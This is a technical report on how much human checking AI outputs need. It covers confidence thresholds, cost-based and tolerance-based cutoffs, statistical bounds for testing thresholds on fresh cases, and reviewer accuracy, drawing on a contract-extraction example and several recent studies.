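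Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives a similar result for a reviewer who decides how long to spend on each draft. In this setup, the chance that an error is still undiscovered shrinks exponentially with checking time, and the reviewer stops when another minute would cost more than it is likely to save. If the reviewer knows the model's true error rate, errors slip through at the same rate however accurate the model is, until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. Up to that point, a better model only shortens the review, and the time saved grows slowly. If it takes five minutes on average to find an error, a fall in the error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes per draft, and a fall from 1% to 0.1% saves another 11.5, provided that errors are costly enough to make checking worthwhile throughout.

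The last row of the table shows the least welcome outcome, in which errors fall but the review load stays at 20%. Suppose the new model reads poor scans much better than the old one but still misses amendments on the last page of a contract. The old model already had low confidence on the poor scans, so reviewers would have caught the errors that disappear. Bands A and B still contain 60 and 90 errors, while bands C and D now contain 50 each. If the confidence scores don't change, flagging only band D would leave 200 errors in 9,200 unflagged fields, or 2.17%, so the company has to keep flagging band C too.

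With perfect reviewers, the final error rate doesn't improve either. It stays at 1.5% because the base error rate has halved, from 5% to 2.5%, while the share of errors that escape the flags has doubled, from 30% to 60%. The unflagged error rate at any threshold depends only on the outputs above that threshold, so improvements below it don't change that rate. The upgrade does help if reviewers miss some flagged errors. If they catch 80% of them, they miss 20 instead of 70, and the final error rate is 1.7% instead of 2.2%.

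The coarse bands exaggerate the contrast between these outcomes. If the company could check a random part of a band instead of the whole band, the smallest review load that meets the 2% tolerance would be 18.9% with the old model. It would fall to 4.3% if errors halved in every band, but only to 15.4% if they halved in bands C and D alone.

### What brings the load down

The review load can fall if the model makes fewer confident errors. Halving the errors in bands C and D alone corrects 250 errors but saves no checks, because the company still falls just short of being able to lower the threshold. If the new model also corrected 16 of the 200 errors with a confidence of 70 or more, flagging only band D would leave an error rate of exactly 2%, and the company could skip 1,200 checks.

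The load also falls when the model becomes more confident about fields it used to get wrong and now gets right. If the 250 corrected fields all moved up to band A, the program would flag 1,750 fields instead of 2,000. The saving is modest because most of the flagged fields were already right. Even a model that corrected all 350 flagged errors, with high confidence, would leave those 1,650 correct fields in the review queue. To remove them, the model has to become more confident about them without also becoming more confident about its mistakes.

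A perfect ranking shows how much of the load comes from this kind of misplaced doubt. If the program flagged only wrong outputs, a base error rate e and a tolerance t would require a load of

**(e − t) ÷ (1 − t).**

With a tolerance of 2%, that is 3.1% for the old contract model and 0.5% for the new one. The rest of the 20% load comes from imperfect discrimination. Two models can therefore have almost the same accuracy but need very different amounts of checking. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this in *READY or Not* with two systems for auditing patient records. The systems were right in 72.8% and 72.5% of cases, but to reach the same target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with the first and 29.6% with the second.

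Upgrades of real models show both kinds of change. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. For several pairs of older and newer models, Cacioli examined how the newer model responded to the questions that the older one had got wrong with a confidence of at least 70.

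| Older and newer model | Confident errors by older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek R1 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 |

The Gemma upgrade mostly removed confident errors, which is good for the review load. But Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that the earlier model had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 90.8.

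The move from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. Average confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89.1 to 81.2, so a threshold could catch more of them. But confidence also fell on the answers that Opus 4.5 corrected, from 85.7 to 77.9, so a company with a threshold of 85 could have checked more answers that were now right. After Opus 4.5, AUROC stayed at about 0.80 while accuracy kept rising. These counts are small and come from one prompt on one test, but they show that a company can't predict from accuracy alone whether an upgrade will reduce its checking.

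### Each further check finds fewer errors

A stricter tolerance can add many checks while catching few extra errors. With the old contract model, each error caught takes 3.6 checks in band D but 22 in band B. Raising the threshold from 85 to 95 doubles the load from 2,000 fields to 4,000, but the second 2,000 checks find only 90 errors, compared with 350 for the first 2,000.

Real figures can look similar. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (Li, 2026) describes a small model trained to read reports of medical trials and decide whether a treatment had significantly raised an outcome, significantly lowered it, or made no significant difference. It got 89 of 1,218 test questions wrong, or 7.3%. The results break down by confidence as follows:

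| Answers, by confidence | Number | Wrong | Reviews per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confident 20% | 243 | 64 | 3.8 |
| Next 45% | 548 | 25 | 22 |
| Most confident 35% | 427 | 0 | no errors to catch |

Checking the least confident fifth would catch 72% of the errors and leave an error rate of 2.6% among the rest. Catching the remaining 25 errors would take more than twice that many additional checks. These figures are single points on one curve, and Li computed no margins of error for them, so the exact ratios could differ on another set of trials.

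Reviewing more cells would bring sharply lower returns in a system that fills in tables of clinical-trial results, described in *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026). The system flags a cell when two AI agents disagree about its value or when a separate check can't confirm it. The flags covered 15.6% of cells and 40% of the errors, and 27% of the flagged cells were wrong. Reviewing the flagged cells would raise the accuracy score from 91.7% to 95.2%, assuming the reviewer fixes every error. Also reviewing the cells that both agents left empty would increase the review load to 63.4% of cells but raise the score only to 98.0%.

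Each percentage point of review load added about 0.23 points of accuracy in the first stage and 0.06 in the second. Choosing at random among the unreviewed cells would have raised accuracy to about 97.9%, so the second rule for choosing cells was hardly better than chance at finding the remaining errors.

The base error rate also limits the share of errors that a small review load can catch. The capture rate can't exceed the review load divided by the base error rate, and it reaches that limit only if every flagged output is wrong. Gulati and Wunder tested three open models on two sets of math problems, using two confidence signals, and flagged the 5% of answers with the lowest confidence. The flags caught between 8% and 49% of the errors.

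Much of that range comes from how often the models were wrong to begin with, not from the quality of the signals. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of the harder problems wrong, so a 5% review load could catch at most 10.1% of its errors. One signal, a probe, caught 10.1%, so practically every answer it flagged was wrong, yet about 47% of the unflagged answers were wrong too. On the easier problems, Gemma 3 12B had a base error rate of only 6.1%. There the probe caught 49% of the errors, and although its precision was lower, at about 59%, only 3.3% of the unflagged answers were wrong.

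### How much checking a 1% tolerance takes

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured the load for several kinds of office work at a fixed tolerance. The study covers six tasks that financial firms do every day:

- extracting fixed fields from fund documents
- screening names against a reference list
- reconciling a closing balance with a log of transactions
- classifying clients under European financial rules
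- summarising a filing, with a source for each claim
- comparing fees and other terms across four filings

Ahuja tested four models on each task in three configurations. In the first, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each element of the output, and to decline where the document didn't support an answer. The third added a second pass in which the model checked its output against the source and corrected it. Ahuja ran each of the 72 combinations of model, task and configuration three times, which produced 5,093 scored elements.

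In a demonstration consisting of a single run on a single case, the model got every element right in 57 of the 72 combinations. Only 32 passed a stricter test, which required at least 99% accuracy across all runs, the same output each time, citations that occur in the source, and a confidence signal with an AUROC of at least 0.70. Of the 25 that passed the demonstration but failed the stricter test, 22 fell short on accuracy and 15 on the confidence signal.

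To calculate the load, Ahuja assumed that a reviewer checks the least confident elements first and set a tolerance of 1% for the errors left behind. Someone who already knows which outputs were wrong can pick the confidence threshold that would have met this tolerance with the fewest checks. A company doesn't yet know this about new work, so it has to choose the threshold in advance. Ahuja did this by setting the threshold on half of the cases and applying it to the other half.

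| Configuration | Accuracy | AUROC | Load, threshold set with hindsight | Load, threshold set in advance | Tolerance held on new cases | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | none | 37.5% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 s |
| Citations and confidence | 94.8% | 0.63 | 40.0% | 48.8% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 s |
| With self-verification | 94.8% | 0.65 | 47.0% | 43.5% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 s |

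With thresholds set in advance, the review load fell from 100% to 49% when the models had to cite sources and state their confidence, and to 44% with self-verification. Accuracy didn't detectably improve. Between the plain and the self-verifying configuration, it rose in 4 combinations of model and task and fell in 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The load fell because reviewers now had a signal, though a weak one, for deciding what to skip. The contract model showed the opposite pattern, with errors halving while its load stayed at 20%.

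The plain configuration's review load is 100% because the calculation sends everything to review when there are no confidence scores on which to set a threshold. A company could review less by looking at tasks separately. All the models extracted every fixed field correctly in every configuration, so a pilot would have supported releasing those fields with little or no checking, even without confidence scores. Reconciliation was right only about 80% of the time and would have needed much more checking.

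Ahuja concludes that choosing thresholds with hindsight understates the review load by a factor of about 2.7. That factor comes from the plain configuration alone (100% against 37.5%), where the comparison is really between having no way to rank outputs and having one. Once the models stated their confidence, the factor was 1.2 (49% against 40%). With self-verification, the load was lower with thresholds set in advance (44%) than with hindsight (47%), although hindsight is supposed to give the minimum. This can happen when thresholds set in advance are too low for the new cases, so reviewers check too little and too many errors get through. Errors exceeded the tolerance in 4 of 20 combinations with self-verification. The drop from 49% to 44% is therefore weak evidence that self-verification saves work, especially as the hindsight load, which meets the tolerance by design, went up.

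According to the abstract, only self-verification broke the tolerance, but in the results the configuration with citations and confidence also broke it, in 3 of 20 combinations. A gap between 17 and 16 successes is too small to separate the two configurations. The study also has only one author and a small set of cases. A script generated the documents for four of the six tasks, and Ahuja acknowledges that they are cleaner than real ones. One answer key was wrong, so two models were marked down for correct answers, which Ahuja noticed only because the result looked implausible.

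The general finding that a weak signal and a strict tolerance produce a heavy review load fits the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the exact percentages. If the models had flagged only their wrong elements, the load would have averaged under 10% across the tasks. The 49% figure is less safe to use as a forecast for a company's own work. Review load also isn't the same as a share of working time. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that reviewers could skip about 76% of field checks but became only about 20% more productive.

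### Why a small load sometimes achieves much more

Other studies report large gains from very little checking. *HARISSA* (2026) describes a system that removes 32% of the wrong answers on medical exam questions by sending 8.7% of the questions to a person, nearly four times as many as it would remove by choosing questions at random. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) reports even larger gains.

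Zellinger and Thomson gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They used the length of a model's reasoning as a confidence signal, because models tend to write more when a problem is hard for them. The questions with the longest reasoning went to a human expert, whom the calculation assumed to be always right. Qwen3 235B got 2.8% of the questions wrong when it answered all of them. When it deferred 7.5% of them, about 1% of its remaining answers were wrong. These figures imply that the deferred questions included about two-thirds of the errors, and that the expert had to answer about four questions for each error avoided.

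Qwen3 made only 14 mistakes in all, so these results are based on small numbers. The paper gives the remaining error rate as 1% in one place and 0.5% in another, a difference of two or three questions. Zellinger and Thomson also chose the cutoff using the same questions they used to measure the result, so a cutoff fixed in advance might perform worse.

The review load was 7.5% in the Qwen3 study and 49% in *The Checking Problem*, though both ended near a 1% error rate. Part of the difference comes from how far the error rates had to fall. Qwen3 only had to go from 2.8% to 1%, which would have taken a load of 1.8% with perfect flags. In *The Checking Problem*, the models that cited sources and stated their confidence got about 8% of elements wrong on an average task and 20% in reconciliation, and they had to reach 1% on each task. Their confidence signal was also weak, with an AUROC of 0.63,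 so reviewers had to check many correct elements along with the wrong ones.

The studies also report different parts of the risk-coverage curve. Zellinger and Thomson look at what a small review load achieves, where the curve is steepest. Ahuja fixes the error rate and counts all the checks needed to reach it, including the unproductive ones at the end. Both results can hold for the same system. For the old contract model, a load of 8% catches 44% of the errors, but meeting a 1% tolerance takes a load of 40%.

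The other two models in *Fail Fast, or Ask* show that accuracy alone is a poor guide to review load. DeepSeek R1 got 5.8% of the questions wrong, and sending the 20% with the longest reasoning to a human cut this to about 3%. OpenAI's o3 got only 3.8% wrong, but the length of its reasoning did not help identify its mistakes, and sending questions to a human brought no improvement at any load up to 20%. A team that could tolerate 3% errors could have used this signal to meet its limit with R1 at a 20% load, but not with o3.

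## Setting the threshold and testing it on new cases

A company has to choose its threshold using a sample of fields whose correct values people have established, then test whether the threshold works on fields outside the sample. The company can base its choice on costs, on how much error it can tolerate, or on the hours available for checking.

### Choosing by cost

A check is worthwhile if it saves more than it costs. Let p be the chance that a field is wrong, k the cost of checking it, L the cost of an escaped error (one that stays in the released data) and s the reviewer success. Leaving the field unchecked costs pL on average. Checking it costs k, plus p(1 − s)L for the errors that the reviewer misses. Checking is therefore cheaper when k + p(1 − s)L < pL, which simplifies to

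**p × s × L > k, or p > k ÷ (s × L).**

With a perfect reviewer (s = 1), this is the rule Chow published in 1970. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021) state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, with a loss of 1 for an error and c for declining to answer. The machine should then decline whenever its chance of being right is 1 − c or less.

Suppose checking a contract field takes 3 minutes and an escaped error later causes 60 minutes of extra work. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold is 3 ÷ 60 = 5%, so the company should flag bands C and D. If an escaped error causes 600 minutes of extra work, the threshold is 0.5%, and the company should check everything, because even band A has an error rate of 1%. The next table shows the total hours spent on checking and lost through escaped errors.

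| Bands checked | Hours of checking | Total hours, error costs 60 minutes | Total hours, error costs 600 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 500 | 5,000 |
| D | 40 | 320 | 2,840 |
| C and D | 100 | 250 | 1,600 |
| B, C and D | 200 | 260 | 800 |
| All | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The estimate of L can be rough. A threshold of 85 minimizes total time if an escaped error wastes 28 to 67 minutes, and a threshold of 95 does so if it wastes 67 to 300 minutes. Above 300 minutes, checking every field takes the least total time.

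If reviewers catch only 80% of the errors they look at, each check is less worthwhile and the cut rises from 5% to 6.25%, which still flags bands C and D. Reviewers who spoil correct values change the result more. If they turn 1% of the correct values they see into wrong ones, 300 hours spent on band A would remove at most 60 errors and add about 59, so checking that band would be a waste of time even if errors were very expensive.

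Chow's rule requires knowing only whether the chance of being right is above a cutoff. As Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out, if declining costs 0.2, the cutoff is 0.8. The decision is the same whether the chance is 0.88 or 0.96. The company still has to know which stated confidence corresponds to its cutoff, a 5% chance of error. In band B, the contract fields with a stated confidence of 85 to 94, 95.5% are right, so the rule does not call for flagging them. Setting the threshold at a stated confidence of 95 would flag them anyway and double the review load.

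The rule suits work in which some errors do more harm than others. A wrong notice period may do far more harm than a wrong governing law, so each type of field gets its own threshold. The rule's weakness is that somebody has to put a number on the harm an error does. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult when the consequences of an error and of declining to answer are measured in different units, such as harm to a patient and minutes of a doctor's time.

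### Choosing by error tolerance

A company that doesn't know what an error costs can still set the highest error rate it will accept among unflagged outputs. It then picks the lowest threshold that meets this limit, because lowering the threshold never flags more outputs. Shen proves that this gives the smallest review load even when the error rate goes up and down as the threshold changes.

The tolerance applies to the average over all unflagged fields, so some of them can be much less reliable than that average. A threshold of 85 meets a tolerance of 2% even though 4.5% of the fields in band B are wrong, because the many safer fields in band A bring the average down. Franc and colleagues show that the best cut on an individual output's chance of error is never below the tolerance and is usually above it. Flagging every field with more than a 2% chance of error would double the review load,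 although the threshold of 85 already meets the tolerance.

This averaging can hide a high error rate in one type of field. If most notice periods fell into band B, the error rate in that column of the database would be near 4.5%. A company with users who rely only on that column should set a tolerance for each type of field.

A tolerance also implies how much review time is worth spending to prevent an escaped error. With 3-minute checks and perfect reviewers, a company that insists on a 1% tolerance and therefore uses a threshold of 95 is acting as if preventing one escaped error is worth between 67 minutes and 5 hours of review. If managers think it is worth ten minutes, the tolerance is too strict.

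### Choosing by budget

Some teams have a fixed number of hours and check the least confident outputs until the time runs out. With 60 hours, the contract reviewers can check 1,200 fields, enough to cover all of band D and a third of band C. They would find about 263 of the 500 errors, and 2.7% of the unchecked fields would be wrong.

A fixed review budget keeps the workload predictable but lets the error rate vary. If the next batch contains more poor scans, a company with a fixed threshold has more fields to check, while one with a fixed budget checks the same number and releases more errors. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) treats review under a budget as a separate problem, in which the aim is to choose inspections so that wrong answers don't remain below the cutoff.

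When checks take different amounts of time, the least confident output isn't always the best one to check next. Reviewers save the most in the time they have if they rank outputs by expected saving per minute, p × s × L ÷ k. If errors in two fields are equally serious and reviewers are equally good at checking both, a field with a 10% chance of error that takes 2 minutes to check should come before one with a 20% chance that takes 10 minutes.

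dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, tested a fixed budget on tweets about natural disasters. Four older models did two tasks. In one, they decided whether a tweet was useful for humanitarian aid, and in the other they sorted tweets into five types of information. The tests covered 6,000 tweets from 16 disasters, and a disaster manager was to check 20% of the results.

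The researchers compared two ways of selecting that 20%. One was to ask the model, one tweet at a time, for the probability that the classification was right, and select the tweets with the lowest probabilities. The other was to show the model a list of 25, 50 or 100 classified tweets and ask it to pick the 20% most likely to be wrong. The figures below average their GPT-4o results over the disasters. They show the share of tweets that would be right after checking if the manager corrected every error in the selected set.

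| Tweets checked | Useful for aid or not | Type of information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| 20% at random | 79.1% | 92.7% |
| 20% with the lowest individual probabilities | 86.8% | 96.5% |
| 20% picked from lists of 50 | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| 20% picked from lists of 100 | 89.3% | 95.2% |

Individual probabilities beat random selection in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster. Selecting tweets from a list worked slightly better for GPT-4o on the first task, and it was quicker. Llama 3.1 8B took 3 seconds to select from one list of 100 tweets but 18.4 seconds to rate the same tweets separately.

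dela Cruz and colleagues nevertheless consider the individual probabilities more reliable, because the models handled the lists erratically. They picked too many or too few tweets, repeated some, or altered the identifiers. Shuffling a list also changed the selection. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.26 to 0.72 for GPT-4o on the first task. The list results for the smaller models deserve less trust in any case. For Llama on one earthquake, the reported accuracy falls from 73% to 71% after perfect checking, which can't happen if both figures cover the same tweets.

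The study also looked for the best number of outputs to check but did not find one. Accuracy kept rising as people checked more, and for almost every model it reached 100% only when they checked everything. The review budget therefore has to be based on the cost of reviewers' time or the number of reviewers available.

### Why a threshold looks better on the sample used to choose it

Suppose the true error rate among unflagged fields at some threshold is 2.5%, and the company tolerates 2%. Its sample contains 400 fields above that threshold, so about 10 of them should be wrong. About a third of the time, the sample will contain 8 or fewer errors by chance, and the threshold will seem to pass. If the company tries a dozen thresholds and takes the lowest one that passes, it favours thresholds at which the sample happened to contain fewer errors than expected. The error rate on new fields will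 therefore tend to be higher than the rate in the sample.

A selection rule can miss its target even when the sample and the new cases come from the same source. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct an exact example in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, in which a published rule misses its target on average. The rule keeps a running total as it moves from the most confident output to the least. With a tolerance of 2%, each right output lowers the total by 0.02 and each wrong one raises it by 0.98. The total rises and falls, and the rule stops at the last point where it is low enough, which may simply follow a lucky run of right outputs.

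Wang and colleagues instead start from a threshold already shown to be safe on separate data and search only a limited distance beyond it. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the starting threshold leaves 60% of outputs unflagged, with a true error rate of 2%. With 1,000 outputs to search, their formula lets the threshold move past at most 18 more outputs. The guarantee covers the error rate averaged over many repetitions of the whole procedure, so a single threshold can still exceed the tolerance.

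### Choose, add a margin, freeze, test

The simplest protection is to test the threshold on cases that played no part in choosing it. Chatrath and colleagues set out such a procedure, which for the contracts looks like this:

1. Draw a random sample of contracts from the work the system will do, and have careful readers establish the right value of every field, including the confident ones.
2. Split the contracts at random into two sets. Keep all fields from one contract together, because one bad scan can cause several errors at once.
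3. On the first set, settle the prompt, the confidence signal, the standard of correctness and the threshold. Choose a threshold that beats the real target by a margin.
4. Freeze all of these choices before looking at the results on the second set.
5. Apply the frozen threshold to the second set once, and calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be.
6. Release unflagged fields only if that upper limit is within the tolerance. If it isn't, choose again and draw a new test set.

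A company can easily invalidate the final test by adjusting the threshold after a failure and then running the same test again. It has then used the test cases to choose the threshold, so they no longer count as new cases.

The company also has to repeat the test when the model, the prompt or the kind of document changes. If it changes only its tolerance or its estimate of reviewer success, it can recalculate the threshold from stored results, but it still has to test the new threshold on fresh cases.

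### How much a passed test proves

Step 5 usually relies on the Clopper-Pearson bound. If k of n unflagged test outputs are wrong, the bound U is the error rate at which a sample of n would contain k errors or fewer with a probability of only δ:

**Σ C(n, i) Uⁱ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed from i = 0 to k.**

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. With δ = 0.05, the true error rate is below U in at least 95% of such tests. If the test finds no errors, U = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is 1.5% for 200 outputs. A company would need 299 correct outputs, with no errors, to get U down to 1%.

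This example uses a second set of 1,000 contract fields and assumes that errors are independent and occur at the same rate as in the full batch. At a threshold of 85, the set contains 800 unflagged fields, 15 of them wrong. The measured error rate is 1.875%, but U is 2.9%, so the threshold does not meet a tolerance of 2%. At the same measured rate, the company would need more than 30,000 unflagged test fields to bring U below 2%.

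At a threshold of 95, the set contains 600 unflagged fields, 6 of them wrong, and U is 1.96%. This passes, but a seventh error would have pushed U to 2.2%. A company that wants evidence of a 2% error rate and has only 1,000 test fields therefore has to check 40% of its fields instead of 20%. Step 3 requires a margin because a threshold that only just meets the target on the first set will usually fail on the second, even if luck played no part in choosing it.

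A company that tests several thresholds on the same set needs to correct for the number of tests. Each test has a 5% chance of passing a threshold that should have failed, and these chances can add up. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so a company that tries 20 uses δ = 0.0025 for each. If the company instead chooses a threshold on one set and tests it on another, it needs no correction. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) proves guarantees for both methods.

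*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses another method that needs no correction. It tests thresholds from the strictest to the loosest, stops at the first failure and keeps the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed in advance, the method can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test by chance.

Suppose the company has 2,000 fields with known answers. The next table shows what each method would establish about a threshold of 95.

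| Method | Unflagged fields tested | Wrong | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose on 1,000 fields, test on the other 1,000 | 600 | 6 | 1.96% |
| Use all 2,000, correct for 3 thresholds | 1,200 | 12 | 1.81% |
| Use all 2,000, correct for 20 thresholds | 1,200 | 12 | 2.11% |
| Use all 2,000, go from strictest to loosest | 1,200 | 12 | 1.62% |

Testing thresholds from strictest to loosest gives the lowest bound here, but the test can stop at the first threshold. A threshold that leaves fewer than 149 test fields unflagged can't pass a 2% tolerance even if all of them are right, so the sequence has to begin at one that leaves at least 149. Splitting the data gives a higher bound, but it lets the company try any number of prompts and signals on the first 1,000 fields.

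### Certificates for small models

Shen calculated such bounds for the eleven small open models described earlier, on school science questions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For each pair of model and question set, Shen used 200 questions to choose a threshold. The procedure selected the lowest threshold whose bound was within the tolerance, after correcting for testing every distinct confidence level, about 20 on average. With a tolerance of 20%, only 3 of the 22 pairs had a threshold that qualified.

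| Model and questions | Unflagged | Error rate of unflagged answers on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, school science | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, school science | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a tolerance of 10%, no pair received a certificate. The sample size explains much of this. After correcting for 20 levels, a certificate at 10% allows at most 8 errors in 200 unflagged answers. The best model got 8.2% of the science test questions wrong, or about 16 in 200. Without the correction, the limit would be 12 errors, so this model would still have been unlikely to pass with nothing flagged. A stricter threshold could have removed some errors, but it would also have left fewer answers to test, and the models' confidence ranked their answers poorly.

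A refusal can also result from too little evidence. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science test questions correctly, so it would have easily met the 20% tolerance without review. Yet it received no certificate, while Qwen2.5 7B, which was slightly less accurate, received one. The most likely reason is an unlucky sample of 200 questions.

Even with more labelled data, a strict error tolerance can leave most cases for people to check. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) used 1,000 labelled cases at a time to set thresholds for models that judge whether another model's answer to a factual question is right. If a judgment is too uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again. If the new judgment is still too uncertain, the case goes to a person. The tests covered 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. With a tolerance of 20%, the judges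 could decide between 14% and 100% of cases themselves, depending on the combination. With a tolerance of 5%, they could decide at most 21%, and in many combinations they could decide none.

The average error rate over 100 random splits of the data stayed within the tolerance in all 32 combinations. This is weaker than the guarantee, which applies to each single threshold, because some splits could have exceeded the tolerance even though the average did not. The main results also come from searching many pairs of thresholds without correcting for that search. Badshah and colleagues apply the correction only in a separate, more cautious version.

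### Moving a threshold to other work

A certificate covers only cases like those in the sample. Shen took thresholds that met a 20% tolerance on school science questions and applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the tolerance, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Llama 3.1 8B left 96% of its answers unflagged, and about half of those were wrong.

Recalibrating the scores separately for each question set helped only where the problem was the scale of the scores. It brought Gemma 3 12B from 12.6 points over the tolerance to 0.9 points over, as the share of its answers left unflagged fell from 99% to 35%. Llama stayed about 30 points over because its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. For Gemma 3 4B, the transferred threshold flagged every answer. A company that has tested a threshold on supplier contracts should therefore test it again before using it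 on leases, even with the same model and prompt.

A threshold can still work after some conditions change. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later for one judge and two of the question sets. The search results had changed a great deal, with average overlaps of 0.30 and 0.24 between the old and new top three pages (1 would mean identical lists). The old thresholds still kept the average error rate within every tolerance tested. The questions and the judge were the same, and the new pages were apparently about as useful as the old ones, whereas in Shen's test the questions had become harder.

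### Sixteen systems on one clinical task

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI tried their procedure, READY, on 16 AI systems. Each system audited 750 patient records, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gave one of four verdicts and stated its confidence. The researchers chose each threshold on 375 cases and tested it on the other 375.

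Their target was a minimum share of all cases that would be right after review, so a target of 76% means a final error rate of at most 24%. They chose thresholds that reached the target plus 5 percentage points on the first set. A threshold passed if the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for that share on the second set met the target. The next table shows four of the systems.

| System | Accuracy without review | Review load, target 71% | Review load, target 76% | Review load, target 80% |
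|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 12.0% | 29.6% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 12.5% (failed) | 39.2% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 1.1% (failed) | 10.9% (failed) | 37.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 33.6% | 100% | 100% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, the pair mentioned earlier, are almost equally accurate, but Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated correct verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60. The gap in review load is negligible at a target of 71% and grows to almost 18 points at 80%.

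GLM-5.2 was one of the three most accurate systems, and at a target of 76%, its chosen threshold sent only 10.9% of cases to people. On the new cases, the estimate was 76.2%, just above the target, but the lower bound was 72.5%. About 249 of the 334 unreviewed verdicts were right, which is too few to rule out a much lower true rate. Better reviewers couldn't have made this threshold pass, because they saw so few of the cases. GLM-5.2 would have passed with a margin of at least 7.5 points, but its review load would have risen to 32%.

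Gemini 3.1 Pro had the opposite problem. It used only five confidence values, and no threshold short of full review reached the target plus the margin. It passed at 76% only because people would check every case. Coarse scores distort other comparisons too. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence ranked its verdicts better. But Qwen needed a review load of 61.9% and MiniMax only 33.9%, because the lowest threshold available to Qwen overshot the target by 11 points.

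Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets, which gave 496 combinations of system and target. With the 5-point margin, 95% of the thresholds passed on new cases, compared with 46% without it. Overfitting accounts for only part of the difference, because a threshold chosen to just meet the target has a lower bound below the target more often than not, even if its estimate is accurate. The 95% also includes combinations in which people review every case, which pass automatically whenever the target is 90% or lower.

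They pass because the study assumed that 90% of reviewed cases would end up right, which nobody measured. That figure includes verdicts that were already right before the review, so it isn't quite the same as the reviewers' success rate. The published figures imply that Sonnet 5 was wrong on about 50 of the 111 cases sent to people. To reach 90%, reviewers would have to correct about 39 of those without making any correct verdict wrong.

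The assumption that 90% of reviewed cases end up right has a large effect on the review load. Averaged over all 496 combinations, the load was 53% under this assumption, but it would be 39% if every reviewed case ended up right and 76% if only 80% did. Chatrath and colleagues therefore also report the lowest success rate at which each threshold would still pass. At the 76% target, that rate is 68% for Sonnet 5's threshold and 81% for GPT-5.4's.

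The assumed 90% success rate for reviewers also helps explain why every system's review load rises above 90% at a target of 85%. The 5-point margin raises the required accuracy to 90%, the same as the reviewers' success rate. No system's unreviewed verdicts were right that often at any threshold, so leaving a sizeable share of cases unreviewed would pull overall accuracy below 90%. With a smaller margin or more successful reviewers, the same systems could meet the 85% target with less checking.

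## What the human check achieves

Chatrath and colleagues had to assume a success rate for the reviewers in READY, and the review loads they reported depended heavily on it. A flag only puts a wrong value in front of a person, who still has to notice the error, work out the right value and enter it. With bands C and D flagged, contract reviewers who correct 80% of the errors they see leave 2.2% of all fields wrong, compared with 1.5% for perfect reviewers. The 70 errors they fail to correct may do more damage than the unflagged ones, because anyone who looks up those fields will see that a person has checked them.

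When people review only the cases an AI flags, the final error rate depends on the share of errors flagged multiplied by the share of those corrected, so reducing either by a quarter has the same effect. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) shows this in a simulation of payment errors in the US food assistance program. It assumes that an AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of those. When people reviewed only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target with either figure lowered to 60%. When people also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached it with weaker flagging and 24 with weaker correction. Ordinary reviews could catch errors the AI had missed, but no one rechecked cases that had already been reviewed.

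### When a check makes the output better

Reviewers also change right values to wrong ones. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong before the check, s the reviewer success and h the share of right outputs that the reviewer spoils. The check removes es errors and adds (1 − e)h, so it helps only if

**e > h ÷ (s + h).**

With s = 0.8 and h = 0.01, the limit is 1.2%, just above the error rate in band A of the contracts.

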